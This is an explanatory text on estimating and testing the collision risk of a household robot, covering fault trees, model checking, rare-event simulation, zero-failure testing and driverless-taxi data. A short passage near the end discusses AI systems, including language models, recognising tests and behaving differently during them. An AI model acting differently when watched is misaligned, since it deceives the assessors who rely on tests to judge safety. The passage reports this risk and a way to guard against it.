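A manufacturer that wants to add a camera network to the servant robot needs to know how often the robot, with and without the network, would hit someone. Because it can't wait for accidents to find out, engineers model how failures combine, assign a probability to each failure and calculate the collision rate.

### Fault trees

A fault tree starts with the accident and works back to its causes. An AND gate means that all the causes below it must occur together, and an OR gate means that one is enough.

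Suppose the servant robot is driving towards its owner. It hits her if the camera network misses her AND the protective stop fails. The stop fails if its hardware is broken OR if the laser works but does not detect her. If the stop has one channel, a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour and a complete test every 24 hours, the probability that its hardware is broken at a given moment is about 10⁻⁶ × 24 / 2 = 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. If cases the laser misses, such as black skirts or people on the floor, add 8.8 × 10⁻⁵, the stop fails in about one encounter in 10,000. An OR gate roughly adds the probabilities of its causes when they are rare, while an AND gate multiplies them only if the causes are independent.

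Unlike the calculation behind a PL, this tree includes a functional insufficiency, but someone still has to identify black skirts as a possible cause of failure and estimate how often the owner wears one.

Even without probabilities, engineers can use the tree to find the smallest sets of causes that produce the accident. If a set has only one member, that failure causes the accident by itself, and the FAA does not accept such single failures for catastrophic conditions.

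A basic fault tree ignores the order of events. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and Carnevali, 2026) gives the example of a system with mains electricity and a backup supply. The system fails only if the backup fails before the mains does. Dynamic fault trees have special gates for such sequences. Engineers usually calculate the results of a dynamic fault tree by simulation or by translating the tree into another kind of model.

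### Markov chains

A Markov chain is a set of states with a probability for each move from one state to another. These probabilities depend only on the present state, not on how the machine got there. In a discrete-time chain, the machine moves in steps. In a continuous-time chain, each move has a rate λ, and if only one move is possible, it happens within time t with probability 1 − e^(−λt). A channel that runs continuously and fails at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour has a 0.87% probability of failing within a year. A repair is a move back to the working state.

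Probabilistic model checking calculates the probability that such a model satisfies a property, for example that the robot hits nobody for a year. The engineer writes the property in temporal logic, and a tool such as PRISM or Storm solves the equations for all the states. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) describes how engineers use the method to assess SILs. In one early case, researchers checked two designs for an airbag system against the relevant safety standards and identified what caused the violations.

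### When both protections miss the same person

Suppose the servant robot drives towards a person 20 times a day, or 7,300 times a year. The camera network misses 1 person in 1,000, and the protective stop fails in 1 in 10,000 of those cases. The probability of a collision is then 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per approach. The probability of at least one collision in a year is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)⁷³⁰⁰, or about 0.07%.

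That calculation assumes that the stop is no more likely to fail when the cameras do. The table shows what happens if it is.

| Stop fails, among people the cameras miss | Collision per meeting | At least one collision in a year | Collisions a year among 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.07% | 0.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.7% | 7 |
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ | 7% | 73 |
| 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁴ | 52% | 730 |

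A protective stop that fails in one of 10,000 meetings overall produces the result in the last row if all its failures involve people whom the cameras also miss. Separate tests of the cameras and the stop would give the same two failure rates for both the first row and the last. A manufacturer that knows only these rates can conclude only that the yearly probability is between zero and 52%.

The cameras and the laser are unlikely to miss all the same people, but both could miss a person asleep on the floor, much as a common cause can disable two redundant channels.

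### Worst case over the robot's choices

A Markov chain needs a probability for every move, but nobody knows how often a trained planner will choose each route. A Markov decision process doesn't require probabilities for these choices. Each state has one or more actions, and each action has its own probabilities for the next state. A rule that selects the actions is called a policy.

The model checker can find the highest probability of a collision under any policy. It gives a collision the value 1 and a safe arrival the value 0, and works backwards. The worst-case probability p in state s is

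p(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · p(s′)

where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states.

Suppose the robot makes 20 trips a day to the sofa and can go through the hall or the kitchen. In the hall it meets its owner on half its trips, and the cameras miss her 1 time in 100 because the light is poor. In the kitchen it always meets her at a doorway, where the cameras miss her 1 time in 1,000. The robot can go through the doorway slowly or at full speed. At full speed the protective stop fails 1 time in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, because she may appear too close for the robot to brake in time.

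| Choice | Collision per trip | At least one collision in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.36% |
| Kitchen, slowly | 10⁻⁷ | 0.07% |
| Kitchen, at full speed | 10⁻⁶ | 0.73% |

The route through the kitchen is the safest or the most dangerous, depending on what the planner does at the doorway. The worst case of 0.73% covers every mixture of these choices, so it remains valid if the manufacturer retrains the planner. It does not cover actions that the model leaves out, such as reversing through the doorway, and it still depends on the failure rates of the cameras and the stop.

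The same calculation with "min" instead of "max" finds the safest policy. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a project in which mobile robots in offices and care homes used this kind of calculation in their control software. The robots repeated it as their maps changed, balancing several goals.

Once engineers fix a policy, the decision process becomes a Markov chain again. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) uses this chain for a second safety check. After a planner finds the best policy, engineers can extend the chain with transitions into hazardous states and check whether the policy is still safe enough.

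### Statistical model checking

A model of a whole house may have too many states for an exact calculation. Statistical model checking instead estimates the probability by running the model N times with random outcomes and counting how often the event occurs. It need not store all the states, so it can handle very large models. However, it needs a probability for every choice, so by itself it does not give the worst case over all policies.

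The number of runs depends on the acceptable error ε and on δ, the acceptable probability of a larger error. In 1959, Masashi Okamoto proved that the estimate is too high by ε or more with a probability of at most e^(−2Nε²). The same limit applies to estimates that are too low. The total, 2e^(−2Nε²), must be no greater than δ, which gives

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

This bound requires 18,445 runs for an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05). *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) advises against it. An older method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, gives the same guarantee with at most 9,701 runs.

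More seriously, they found that of ten tools that let the user set the error in advance, only two used a statistically sound method by default. The others could give wrong results more often than stated. For example, if no run ends in a collision, a common textbook confidence interval has zero width, which suggests that a collision is impossible.

### Rare events

If the probability of a collision is one in a million, an error of 0.01 is 10,000 times that probability. All 18,445 runs would probably end without a collision, but a robot a hundred times as likely to collide would still have about a one in six chance of the same result. Reducing the error to 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the collision probability, raises N to 1.8 × 10¹⁴. At a thousandth of a second per run, the simulation would take about 5,800 years.

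The bound is so wasteful here because it must hold for every probability, including one half. *Cross-entropy optimisation of importance sampling parameters for statistical model checking* (2012) explains that for rare events the relative error matters, which is the error divided by the probability. To estimate a small probability to within about 10% of its value at 95% confidence, the simulation must produce roughly 400 collisions. If the probability is one in a million, that takes about 400 million runs, or less than five days, but if it is one in a billion, it takes almost 13 years.

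Importance splitting reduces the number of simulation runs needed by dividing a rare event into less rare stages. For the servant robot, 400,000 simulated meetings produce about 400 in which the cameras miss the person. The computer saves these situations and restarts the simulation from them four million times in total, and the stop fails in about 400 of the restarts. This gives an estimated probability of 10⁻⁷ from 4.4 million runs instead of four billion. The error is somewhat larger, at about 14%, and the method works only if the 400 saved situations are varied enough.

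The stages are harder to choose when timing matters. In the example of the two power supplies, the quickest route to failure requires the backup to fail twice, almost as early as possible, and the mains to fail as late as possible, so knowing which supply has already failed is not enough to identify the runs likely to reach the failure. Dengler and colleagues therefore redraw the remaining times during the simulation and abandon runs that can no longer reach the failure before the time limit.

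Exact probabilistic model checking avoids this problem. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) notes that it slows down as the number of states grows, but not as the event becomes rarer. The exact method is therefore clearly better for a small model of the protective stop.

### Models of human behaviour

*Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues, 2020) models a robot that leads a newly registered patient along a hospital corridor. Both move at 0.65 m/s. After t seconds of walking from a rested state, the patient's fatigue is 1 − e^(−0.005t), where 1 means exhaustion. It reaches about 0.99 after 15 minutes, the limit of endurance in the model. When the robot stops, the patient rests and recovers at a similar rate. The robot starts, stops and recharges at random, and the corridor is infinitely long.

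The team calculated the probability that the patient passes out while the robot is moving. It was negligible for the first five minutes and rose above 90% after two hours. The team did not calculate the probability of a collision and had not yet tested the model on real people.

The simulated patient follows whenever the robot moves and never asks for a break, so the 90% is a poor estimate for real patients, who would probably sit down or complain long before fainting. The model is more useful for comparing designs. Lestingi and colleagues suggest that the robot should monitor fatigue and pause when necessary.

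In more recent household models, people do more. In *Anticipate, Adapt, Act* (2026), a person preparing toast walks to the kitchen with probability 0.8, picks up a slice of bread there with probability 0.625 and puts it in the toaster with probability 0.6. The chance that the bread ends up in the toaster is therefore 30%. If each figure is off by up to 0.1, the true chance could be anywhere from 18% to 46%. Small errors in a model of a person can therefore cause a large error in the result.

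People's behaviour also depends on past events. An owner whom the robot bumped yesterday may step aside today or refuse to move. A Markov chain can include this only if its states record the past. With ten possible activities, a chain whose states record the last three needs up to 1,000 states for the owner alone.

A model can also leave some of the person's behaviour open, so that engineers don't have to invent a probability for every human choice. In *Probabilistic Model Checking for Complex Cognitive Tasks*, Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2016) modelled the person as a decision process and analysed the interaction with the robot as a game between two players. But if the owner may do anything, the worst case is that she steps in front of the robot at every opportunity, and hardly any useful robot would pass. Engineers therefore have to exclude some behaviour, and each exclusion is another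 assumption about her.

*Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) instead prompts a language model to play the person. After the robot moves a plate or a laptop, the model generates the person's response, which is to accept the change, undo it or move the object elsewhere. This could make simulated behaviour more varied. The model shouldn't supply probabilities for a safety calculation until someone has compared its responses with those of real residents, especially frail or confused ones.

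### A dressing robot that updates its model

The manufacturer could also start with rough probabilities and correct them while the robot works. *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system for a robot that helps someone put on clothes such as a jacket. The main hazard it covers is a garment that snags and pulls on the person.

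The Markov chain has ten task states, including normal dressing, a possible snag, an undetected snag that gets worse, a request for human help, an attempt by the robot to free the garment, and an aborted task. The requirements include a probability below 10% that the robot aborts the task and above 90% that it finishes dressing the person.

PRISM and another tool, PARAM, compute each result in advance as a formula whose variables are the uncertain probabilities. During dressing, the robot only inserts the current values, which is much faster than running the model checker again. If the risk exceeds a limit, the robot reduces its speed and force or stops.

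The robot updates each probability from its sensor readings and the person's comments. If p₀ is the original estimate, c₀ is the number of observations that it counts for, and k is the number of new observations, the updated value is

p = c₀/(c₀ + k) · p₀ + k/(c₀ + k) · (average of the new observations)

Suppose the designers expect a snag in 10% of dressings and give this estimate the weight of 20 observations. If the garment then snags in four of the next ten dressings, the new estimate is 20/30 × 10% + 10/30 × 40% = 20%. The average can give more weight to recent observations, so the robot adapts if the person's shoulder becomes stiffer.

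Rafiq and colleagues varied the assumed probabilities and calculated how the results changed. They found that reliable human help can make up for a robot that is bad at freeing garments, and vice versa, and that better detection greatly reduces the risk of an undetected snag. Physical trials had tested the robot's basic reactions to snags and discomfort, but the paper reports no trial of the updating model on a robot.

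The simplified formula for undetected snags needs checking. Its inputs are the probability of detecting a possible snag and the probability of continuing to monitor it without acting. When both equal 1, the formula gives −8.25, which cannot be a probability. When the detection probability is 0.5, the calculated risk falls from 0.89 to 0 as the monitoring probability rises from 0 to 1, although the paper describes a higher monitoring probability as more dangerous. The general design does not depend on this formula, but a robot that used it would make bad decisions.

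Updating also leaves out snags that the robot fails to detect, unless the person complains or someone else reports them, and better algebra can't fix this. A person with little feeling in her arm might not complain, so the estimate could stay low even though she needs the most protection.

### Ranges for uncertain probabilities

A single updated value does not show how much evidence supports it. In *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023) calculate with ranges of values instead, and treat common events differently from events that nobody has yet observed.

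For common events, experts can give a range for the rate and a range for how much their opinion should count. Suppose they expect the servant robot's protective stop to act one to three times per 100 hours, and count this opinion as equal to 50 to 200 hours of observation. If the stop then acts ten times in 400 hours, the method gives a range of 2.0 to 2.7 times per 100 hours. The model checker uses such ranges to calculate a range for the final result.

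The probability of an event that nobody has observed is harder to estimate, because the result depends heavily on what people believed beforehand. Zhao and colleagues ask only for a few statements of confidence and calculate the highest and lowest estimates compatible with them. Suppose engineers are 88% sure that the rate of serious injury is at most 10⁻⁸ per hour and 98% sure that it is at most 10⁻⁷. After 1,000 hours without an injury, the highest compatible estimate is still about 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, almost entirely because the engineers initially allowed a 2% chance that the rate is above 10⁻⁷. Reporting the range seems more honest than giving a single reassuring number, and the example shows why long experience on real robots matters.

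The team demonstrated the method on a simulated underwater robot that inspects and cleans the mooring chains of floating wind turbines. Its estimated probability of catastrophic damage could not exceed 5%. The robot recalculated its options before each cleaning attempt and chose the plan that would clean the most chains within its safety and energy limits. At the third chain, two failed attempts reduced the number of acceptable plans from eight to five, and the third attempt succeeded. The simulation shows that a robot can use such calculations to make decisions, but it does not show that the ranges would be correct at sea.

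### Error rates that change with the surroundings

A range is useful only if the quantity it describes stays reasonably stable. Brake wear is fairly stable under known conditions, but a camera network's error rate can vary more because it also depends on what is in front of the camera.

Suppose the network misses one in 10,000 people who are standing or sitting, but 9% of people on the floor. If the person is on the floor in 1% of meetings, the average miss rate is about one in 1,000, as in the example above. If the owner becomes frail and is on the floor in 5% of meetings, the average rises to about one in 220, although nobody has changed the network.

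Engineers can give each kind of scene its own state and error rate in the model. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) describes related work that puts a network's confusion matrix, a table of how often the network mistakes one thing for another, into a Markov model. Separate error rates are better than one average, but only for scenes that the test data represent.

Another mistake is to treat errors in successive images as independent. At 25 images a second and one miss per 1,000 images, this assumption gives a probability of 10⁻⁷⁵ that the network misses a person for a whole second. But a network that fails to recognise a blanket in one image will probably fail in the next as well. The model should therefore use the error rate for a whole encounter, measured on recordings of whole encounters.

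The network's own confidence is not a safe substitute for a measured error rate. Gaus, Ilg and Haeufle (2026), in *When to Act*, studied systems that predict what a person wants to do next so that an assistive device can help. The systems' raw confidence often did not match how often their predictions were right. Correcting it afterwards reduced the mismatch by about a factor of ten, and the device could then be set to act only when the corrected confidence was high. The correction is also derived from data, so it may not hold for a new user or a different home.

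Some researchers use a "perception contract" instead of an error rate for the network. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) explains that such a contract specifies a set of possible outputs for each real situation. Engineers then prove that the machine stays safe whichever of these outputs the network produces. For the servant robot, the contract might allow the estimated distance to a person to be wrong by up to 20 cm. The proof needs no assumption about independence, but it covers only surroundings in which the network's outputs stay within the contract. It would not cover a case where the owner is lying under a blanket and the network reports no person, because that output is outside the contract.

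## Measuring failure rates by testing and operation

A model of the servant robot can combine failure rates, but somebody has to measure them first. The direct way is to run real robots, add up their operating hours and count their failures. A safe robot seldom fails, so the count will often be zero, and the failure rate the manufacturer can claim then depends on how long the test lasted.

### How long a test without failures must be

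If a machine fails at a constant rate of p per hour, the probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−pT). To show that the rate is below p, the manufacturer must test for so long that a machine with a rate of p would probably have failed. At 95% confidence, such a machine may have at most a 5% chance of passing:

e^(−pT) ≤ 0.05, which gives T ≥ ln(20)/p, or about 3/p

| Target rate per hour | Hours without failure | One robot, running continuously | 1,000 robots, ten hours a day |
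|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 3 days |
| 10⁻⁶ (upper limit of PL d) | 3 million | 342 years | 10 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,420 years | 8 years |
| 10⁻⁹ (catastrophic failure condition of an airliner) | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 820 years |

The required test time rises from 3.0/p to about 4.7/p if one failure occurs during the test, and to 6.3/p if two occur. At 95% confidence, a design that just misses the target still passes one time in 20. The probability that a robot that passed meets the target is a separate figure, because it also depends on how reliable the robot was likely to be before the test.

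The testers must also be able to notice a failure. A servant robot can run for months with a broken protective stop if nobody gets in its way, so the testers have to trigger the stop regularly and count how often it fails.

Some failures are better measured per occasion than per hour. By the same rule, showing that the protective stop misses fewer than one person in 10,000 requires about 30,000 approaches without a miss. A robot that meets its owner 20 times a day needs four years for this, but a test rig that pushes a dummy leg in front of the sensor every ten seconds needs three and a half days. However, if all the dummy legs wear pale trousers, the test will not reveal that a sensor cannot detect black wool.

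### The two arguments of 1993

In 1993, two papers argued that testing cannot show that software meets the very low failure rates some industries require. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the mean time to failure is 10¹⁰ hours, so a single test unit would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 units on test, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

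Butler and Finelli then looked for ways to shorten testing. Programmers normally fix each bug that a test reveals, and a reliability growth model extrapolates from the resulting improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

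Voting between separately written programs doesn't avoid the problem either. If each of three programs fails 10⁻⁴ times per hour, and two of them fail together 10⁻⁵ times per hour, a year of testing would probably show no joint failure. An engineer who took this as evidence that the programs fail independently would calculate a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for the whole system, which is more than 300 times too low.

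They found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely. If a system receives one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, it needs only about 1.3 years of testing. The rig with the dummy legs benefits from the same effect. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so engineers cannot test it much faster than it runs in flight.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by treating probability as a degree of belief. If all someone knows about a program is that it has run for 1,000 hours without failing, they should give it only an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. To give it an even chance of surviving 10⁹ hours, they must therefore either watch it run that long without failing or have strong reasons to trust it before the test begins.

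They also explained why debugging brings diminishing returns. In test data from a command and control system, raising the estimated mean time to failure by a factor of 3.7 took nearly 12 times as much total testing. Frequent bugs appear first, so the remaining ones are rarer and fixing each one brings less improvement. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running time. A fix can also add a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it may be.

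Aviation's software standard requires good development practice but no measured failure rate, which Littlewood and Strigini called insufficient. British nuclear guidelines of the time prohibited assuming a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software, which led to separate protective systems. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes a compromise in IEC 61508, which recommends probabilistic testing but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

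In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini still considered their basic message valid. Some engineers had cited it to justify certification without numbers, while others rejected failure probabilities for software altogether. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed with both because they saw probability as the natural way to express the remaining doubt. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what tests can show, since the limit depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible. For the servant robot, this means a large fleet could test a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour for the protective stop, but could not test a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour for any function.

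### 275 million miles

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied the zero-failure rule to automated cars. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show at 95% confidence that automated cars have no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

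A real fleet will eventually have a fatal crash, and the aim is then to estimate its death rate precisely. An estimate within 20% of the true rate requires about 96 deaths. If automated cars are as safe as human drivers, the same hundred cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many deaths, which would take 400 years.

Less serious outcomes are much easier to measure because they are more common. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to support the claim that an autonomous vehicle does no worse. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone cannot demonstrate safety in terms of deaths and injuries before sale. They called for other kinds of evidence and for regulations that can change as the evidence grows.

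### Evidence from before the test

The zero-failure rule does not account for what engineers knew before the test. If they have already proved the braking condition and reviewed every line of the protective stop's code, it seems wasteful to test the stop as if they knew nothing about it.

Bayesian statistics can include such knowledge by assigning each possible failure rate a probability before the test and updating it with the results. But, as with the injury rate in the previous section, the estimate after a test without failures depends heavily on these starting probabilities.

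Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, propose a more cautious version, called conservative Bayesian inference. It again needs only a few statements of confidence, mainly a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than a design goal ε, and it uses the compatible starting probabilities that give the least support to the claim. If the test produces no failures, 95% confidence in a rate below p requires

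T = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

as long as θ is below 95%. Suppose the servant robot's manufacturer wants to show a rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour for the protective stop and designed it for 10⁻⁸.

| Confidence in the design goal before the test | Time without failure, for one robot |
|---|---|
| 10% | 593 years |
| 50% | 340 years |
| 90% | 86 years |
| 95% or more | None |

With 50% prior confidence, the conservative method requires almost the same test time as the ordinary rule. With 95%, it requires no testing because the assessor already has the required confidence. For cars, Zhao and colleagues calculate that the method requires 69 million miles, instead of the ordinary rule's 275 million, if the assessor has 90% prior confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers. With 10% prior confidence, it requires 476 million miles, which is more than the ordinary rule.

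The conservative calculation is especially strict after a failure. In one example with one death observed, it requires 3.9 billion miles of driving even with 90% prior confidence, while a conventional calculation requires 243 million. Under this method, no amount of driving without a death can justify a claim of better safety than the original design goal.

The difficult part is justifying the 90%. A company could use its record as evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who starts with no opinion about a development method and sees it succeed n times out of n should expect it to succeed again with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% therefore takes eight successes in a row, each a product that has shown the required low failure rate. For the protective stop, the short specification and the proof of the braking distance are better reasons for confidence. The camera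 network has neither, so conservative Bayesian inference helps the robot's simple parts much more than its learned ones.

### What driverless taxis have shown

Autonomous vehicles have now driven some of the miles that Kalra and Paddock asked for. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo's taxis had driven 170.7 million miles with no human driver by the end of 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026.

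*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises how these taxis compare with human drivers. In 2024, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the taxis' crashes over their first 7.1 million miles with police-reported crashes of human drivers, adjusting for vehicle type, road type and unreported crashes. Per mile, the taxis had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes.

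Their 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* is the latest peer-reviewed extension of this comparison that the summary covers. It includes 56.7 million miles and divides the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Single-vehicle crashes also showed a statistically significant reduction in injuries.

The number of deaths is still too small for a conclusion. At the US average that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, so taxis as dangerous as human drivers would have a 54% chance of driving that far without a death. At 200 million miles, the chance would still be 11%, above the 5% that the zero-failure rule allows. The national average is also a poor baseline for city taxis because it includes motorways and country roads.

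Waymo employees wrote both crash comparisons, so evidence from other records is useful. Over 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars, third-party insurance claims for injuries were 92% less frequent than for human drivers in general, and 90% less frequent than for drivers of recent cars with modern assistance systems. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* uses the crash reports that all operators of automated cars must file in the United States. It examines the share of crashes of each type, so it needs no mileage data but cannot give a crash rate. Its results point in the same direction as Waymo's.

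This is strong evidence that Waymo's taxis injure fewer people than human drivers do on the same kinds of street, but it doesn't refute the arguments of 1993. At 25 mph, human drivers' injury rate is about 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour and their death rate about 3 × 10⁻⁷, both far above the 10⁻⁹ required in aviation. A fleet of taxis would have to drive 75 billion miles without failure to show that it met the aviation requirement.

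The evidence also arrived only after the taxis were sharing the road with other people. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) mentions "confidence bootstrapping" as a way to limit this risk. A company starts with a small fleet for a short period, and each period of safe operation justifies a somewhat larger fleet. The servant robot's manufacturer could begin with 20 robots, each in a home where a carer is present. They would collect about 6,000 hours of operation in a month, enough to reveal gross mistakes but not to show a failure rate below about 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour.

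### Making rare events happen more often

Most hours of a test are uneventful, so engineers can save time by running the robot's actual software in a simulated home where dangerous situations happen more often than in a real one.

In importance sampling, engineers simulate rare dangerous events more often than they really occur, then correct the estimated failure rate for the difference. Suppose a child runs in front of a servant robot on one trip in 10,000, the robot hits the child in a tenth of these cases, and it never hits anyone otherwise. The collision rate is then one in 100,000 trips, and estimating it to within about 10% takes 40 million ordinary trips, which produce about 400 collisions. If a child runs out on every simulated trip, 4,000 trips produce about as many collisions. The engineers divide the simulated collision rate by 10,000 to get the real one, so the test is 10,000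 times faster.

The correction requires knowing how often children run out in front of the robot. If the estimate assumes one trip in 10,000 but the true frequency is one in 1,000, the true collision rate is ten times the estimate. A simulation with only running children also cannot show whether the robot hits people asleep on the floor.

Adaptive stress testing searches for dangerous situations in simulation. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 for ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. A learning program controls the disturbances in the simulation, such as sensor noise and the pilots' manoeuvres. It receives a reward when the aircraft come too close, and a larger one if the disturbances that led there are likely. This produces plausible failures for developers to study, but it doesn't measure the failure rate, because the program seeks out failures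 instead of sampling encounters as they occur in real life.

Shuo Feng and colleagues combined learned opponents with importance sampling in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). The simulated cars around the test vehicle drive normally most of the time, but they have learned when a sudden lane change or hard braking is most likely to cause a crash. Training skips uneventful moments, and weights correct the results for the added danger. Feng and colleagues report tests 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than natural driving, which would reduce 275 million test miles to between 275,000 and 2,750.

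The saving applies to simulated crashes, which may not match real ones. In *TeraSim* (2025), for example, the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, crashed once every 240 miles in about 6,000 simulated runs, about 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. The planner received the exact positions of all vehicles and the colours of the traffic lights from the simulator, so this rate excludes crashes caused by camera errors. A rate this high would also show up in a few hundred miles of ordinary driving, so the result is little evidence of how well the simulator could measure the crash rate of a planner as safe as a human driver.

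Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that fast computers had made very long simulated tests practical, and that the main doubts were now whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that marks each run as safe or unsafe does so correctly. For the servant robot, engineers could film a few hundred real encounters, recreate them in the simulator and check that the robot stops in the same place. This would uncover errors in the simulated brakes, floors and lighting, but it would give less confidence about a child who runs into the path, because nobody will stage that scene with a real child.

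### New homes and new software

Test results describe how a product performs in particular surroundings. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to predict its reliability at one site from its reliability at another. A servant robot that passed its tests with healthy volunteers in tidy flats may therefore fail much more often with frail residents in cluttered ones.

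A software update raises the same problem, because the earlier hours were logged with the old version. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of that evidence still counts for the new one. The table is for a case in which the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim that it is as safe as human drivers. It shows how many more miles the new version needs, depending on how sure the assessor is that it is no worse than the old one.

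| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

The last figure is larger than the 69 million for the original version because the assessor began with a 10% doubt about the original design but has a 20% doubt about the update. The same table applies to a move from one city to another.

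By the standard applied to the protective stop, a 1% doubt about an update requires about 24 robot-years of further testing, and a 20% doubt requires more than 200. A manufacturer that changes the trained planner every month, and restarts the count each time, collects about 300,000 hours per version from a thousand robots. Even with no failures, this shows only that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁵ per hour. The zero-failure rule therefore favours rare updates, although postponing an update leaves known faults in place.

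The protective stop is separate from the planner, so its own record keeps growing when the planner is updated. But a new planner may make the robot approach people faster or from other directions, in which case the engineers have to check that the old tests covered such approaches.

### Different behaviour during a test

Testing also relies on the machine behaving as it will in use. A conventional protective stop does, unless someone programs it to behave differently, as Volkswagen did with diesel engines that detected emissions tests and reduced their emissions during them. A learned component can behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. If the planner was trained mostly in the laboratory, bare walls and bright lamps may be enough to make it drive more carefully there than in a home.

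A robot that uses a language model for planning might also behave differently in tests if the model can recognise them. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues found that the best language model they studied could tell test conversations from ordinary ones with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They did not study robots, and recognising a test does not by itself change behaviour. Testers can reduce the problem by collecting some of their evidence from ordinary use, where there are no signs of a test to recognise.

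### The hours available at home

At 25 mph, driving 200 million miles takes 8 million hours. A thousand servant robots switched on for ten hours a day would reach that total in a little over two years, but they would stand still for most of that time. If each drove for one hour a day, they would need 22 years. Data from other household robots could not easily replace this driving time. Robot vacuum cleaners have run for far longer, but they are light and low and do not carry hot tea. Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of how similar two products must be before the record of one can be used as evidence for the other.

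Meetings with people are a better measure than hours, and they accumulate faster. A thousand robots that each meet someone 20 times a day have about 600,000 meetings a month. The model in the previous section left open whether the robot hits someone in one meeting out of 10 million or one out of 10,000. A month of operation would distinguish the two rates, because the robots would probably hit no one at the lower rate and about 60 people at the higher one. To limit injuries if the higher rate is correct, it is better to start with volunteers who are steady on their feet and a robot that moves at a quarter of its normal speed.

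Car crashes are also better recorded than accidents with household robots. Police reports and insurance claims show how often human drivers crash, and operators in the United States must report crashes of automated cars. Nobody files a report when a household robot bumps its owner's shin, and an owner with dementia may not remember it the next day. There is also no accepted figure for how often human carers spill tea on people or trip them, so the manufacturer cannot claim that its robot does better.

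The robot therefore has to keep its own records, and these must identify the kind of each failure. Salako and Muhammad show that a log that only counts failures can make software look safer than it is, even when assessors try to interpret it cautiously. A protective stop fails both when it stops the robot needlessly and when it misses a person, but only the second failure can cause an injury such as a broken hip.

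Needless stops are hard to identify because nobody can observe what would have happened if the robot had kept going. Engineers have to estimate this from the recorded speeds and distances, and the estimate depends on how they assume the owner would have moved. Missed people are even harder to identify. When the laser detects someone the cameras missed, engineers can find the disagreement in the log, but a person whom both miss appears in neither record. A pressure-sensitive bumper that logs every contact would record those cases, if the robot touches the person with the bumper rather than its arm.

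## ISO 13482, the safety standard for personal care robots

The servant robot's manufacturer still has to decide which hazards to look for and how much evidence each one needs, even if it can duplicate the brakes, prove the braking distance and count the people the robot fails to detect. The main guidance for robots that work among people outside factories is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014). It was the first safety standard for service robots, and it allows a robot to touch people as part of its work.

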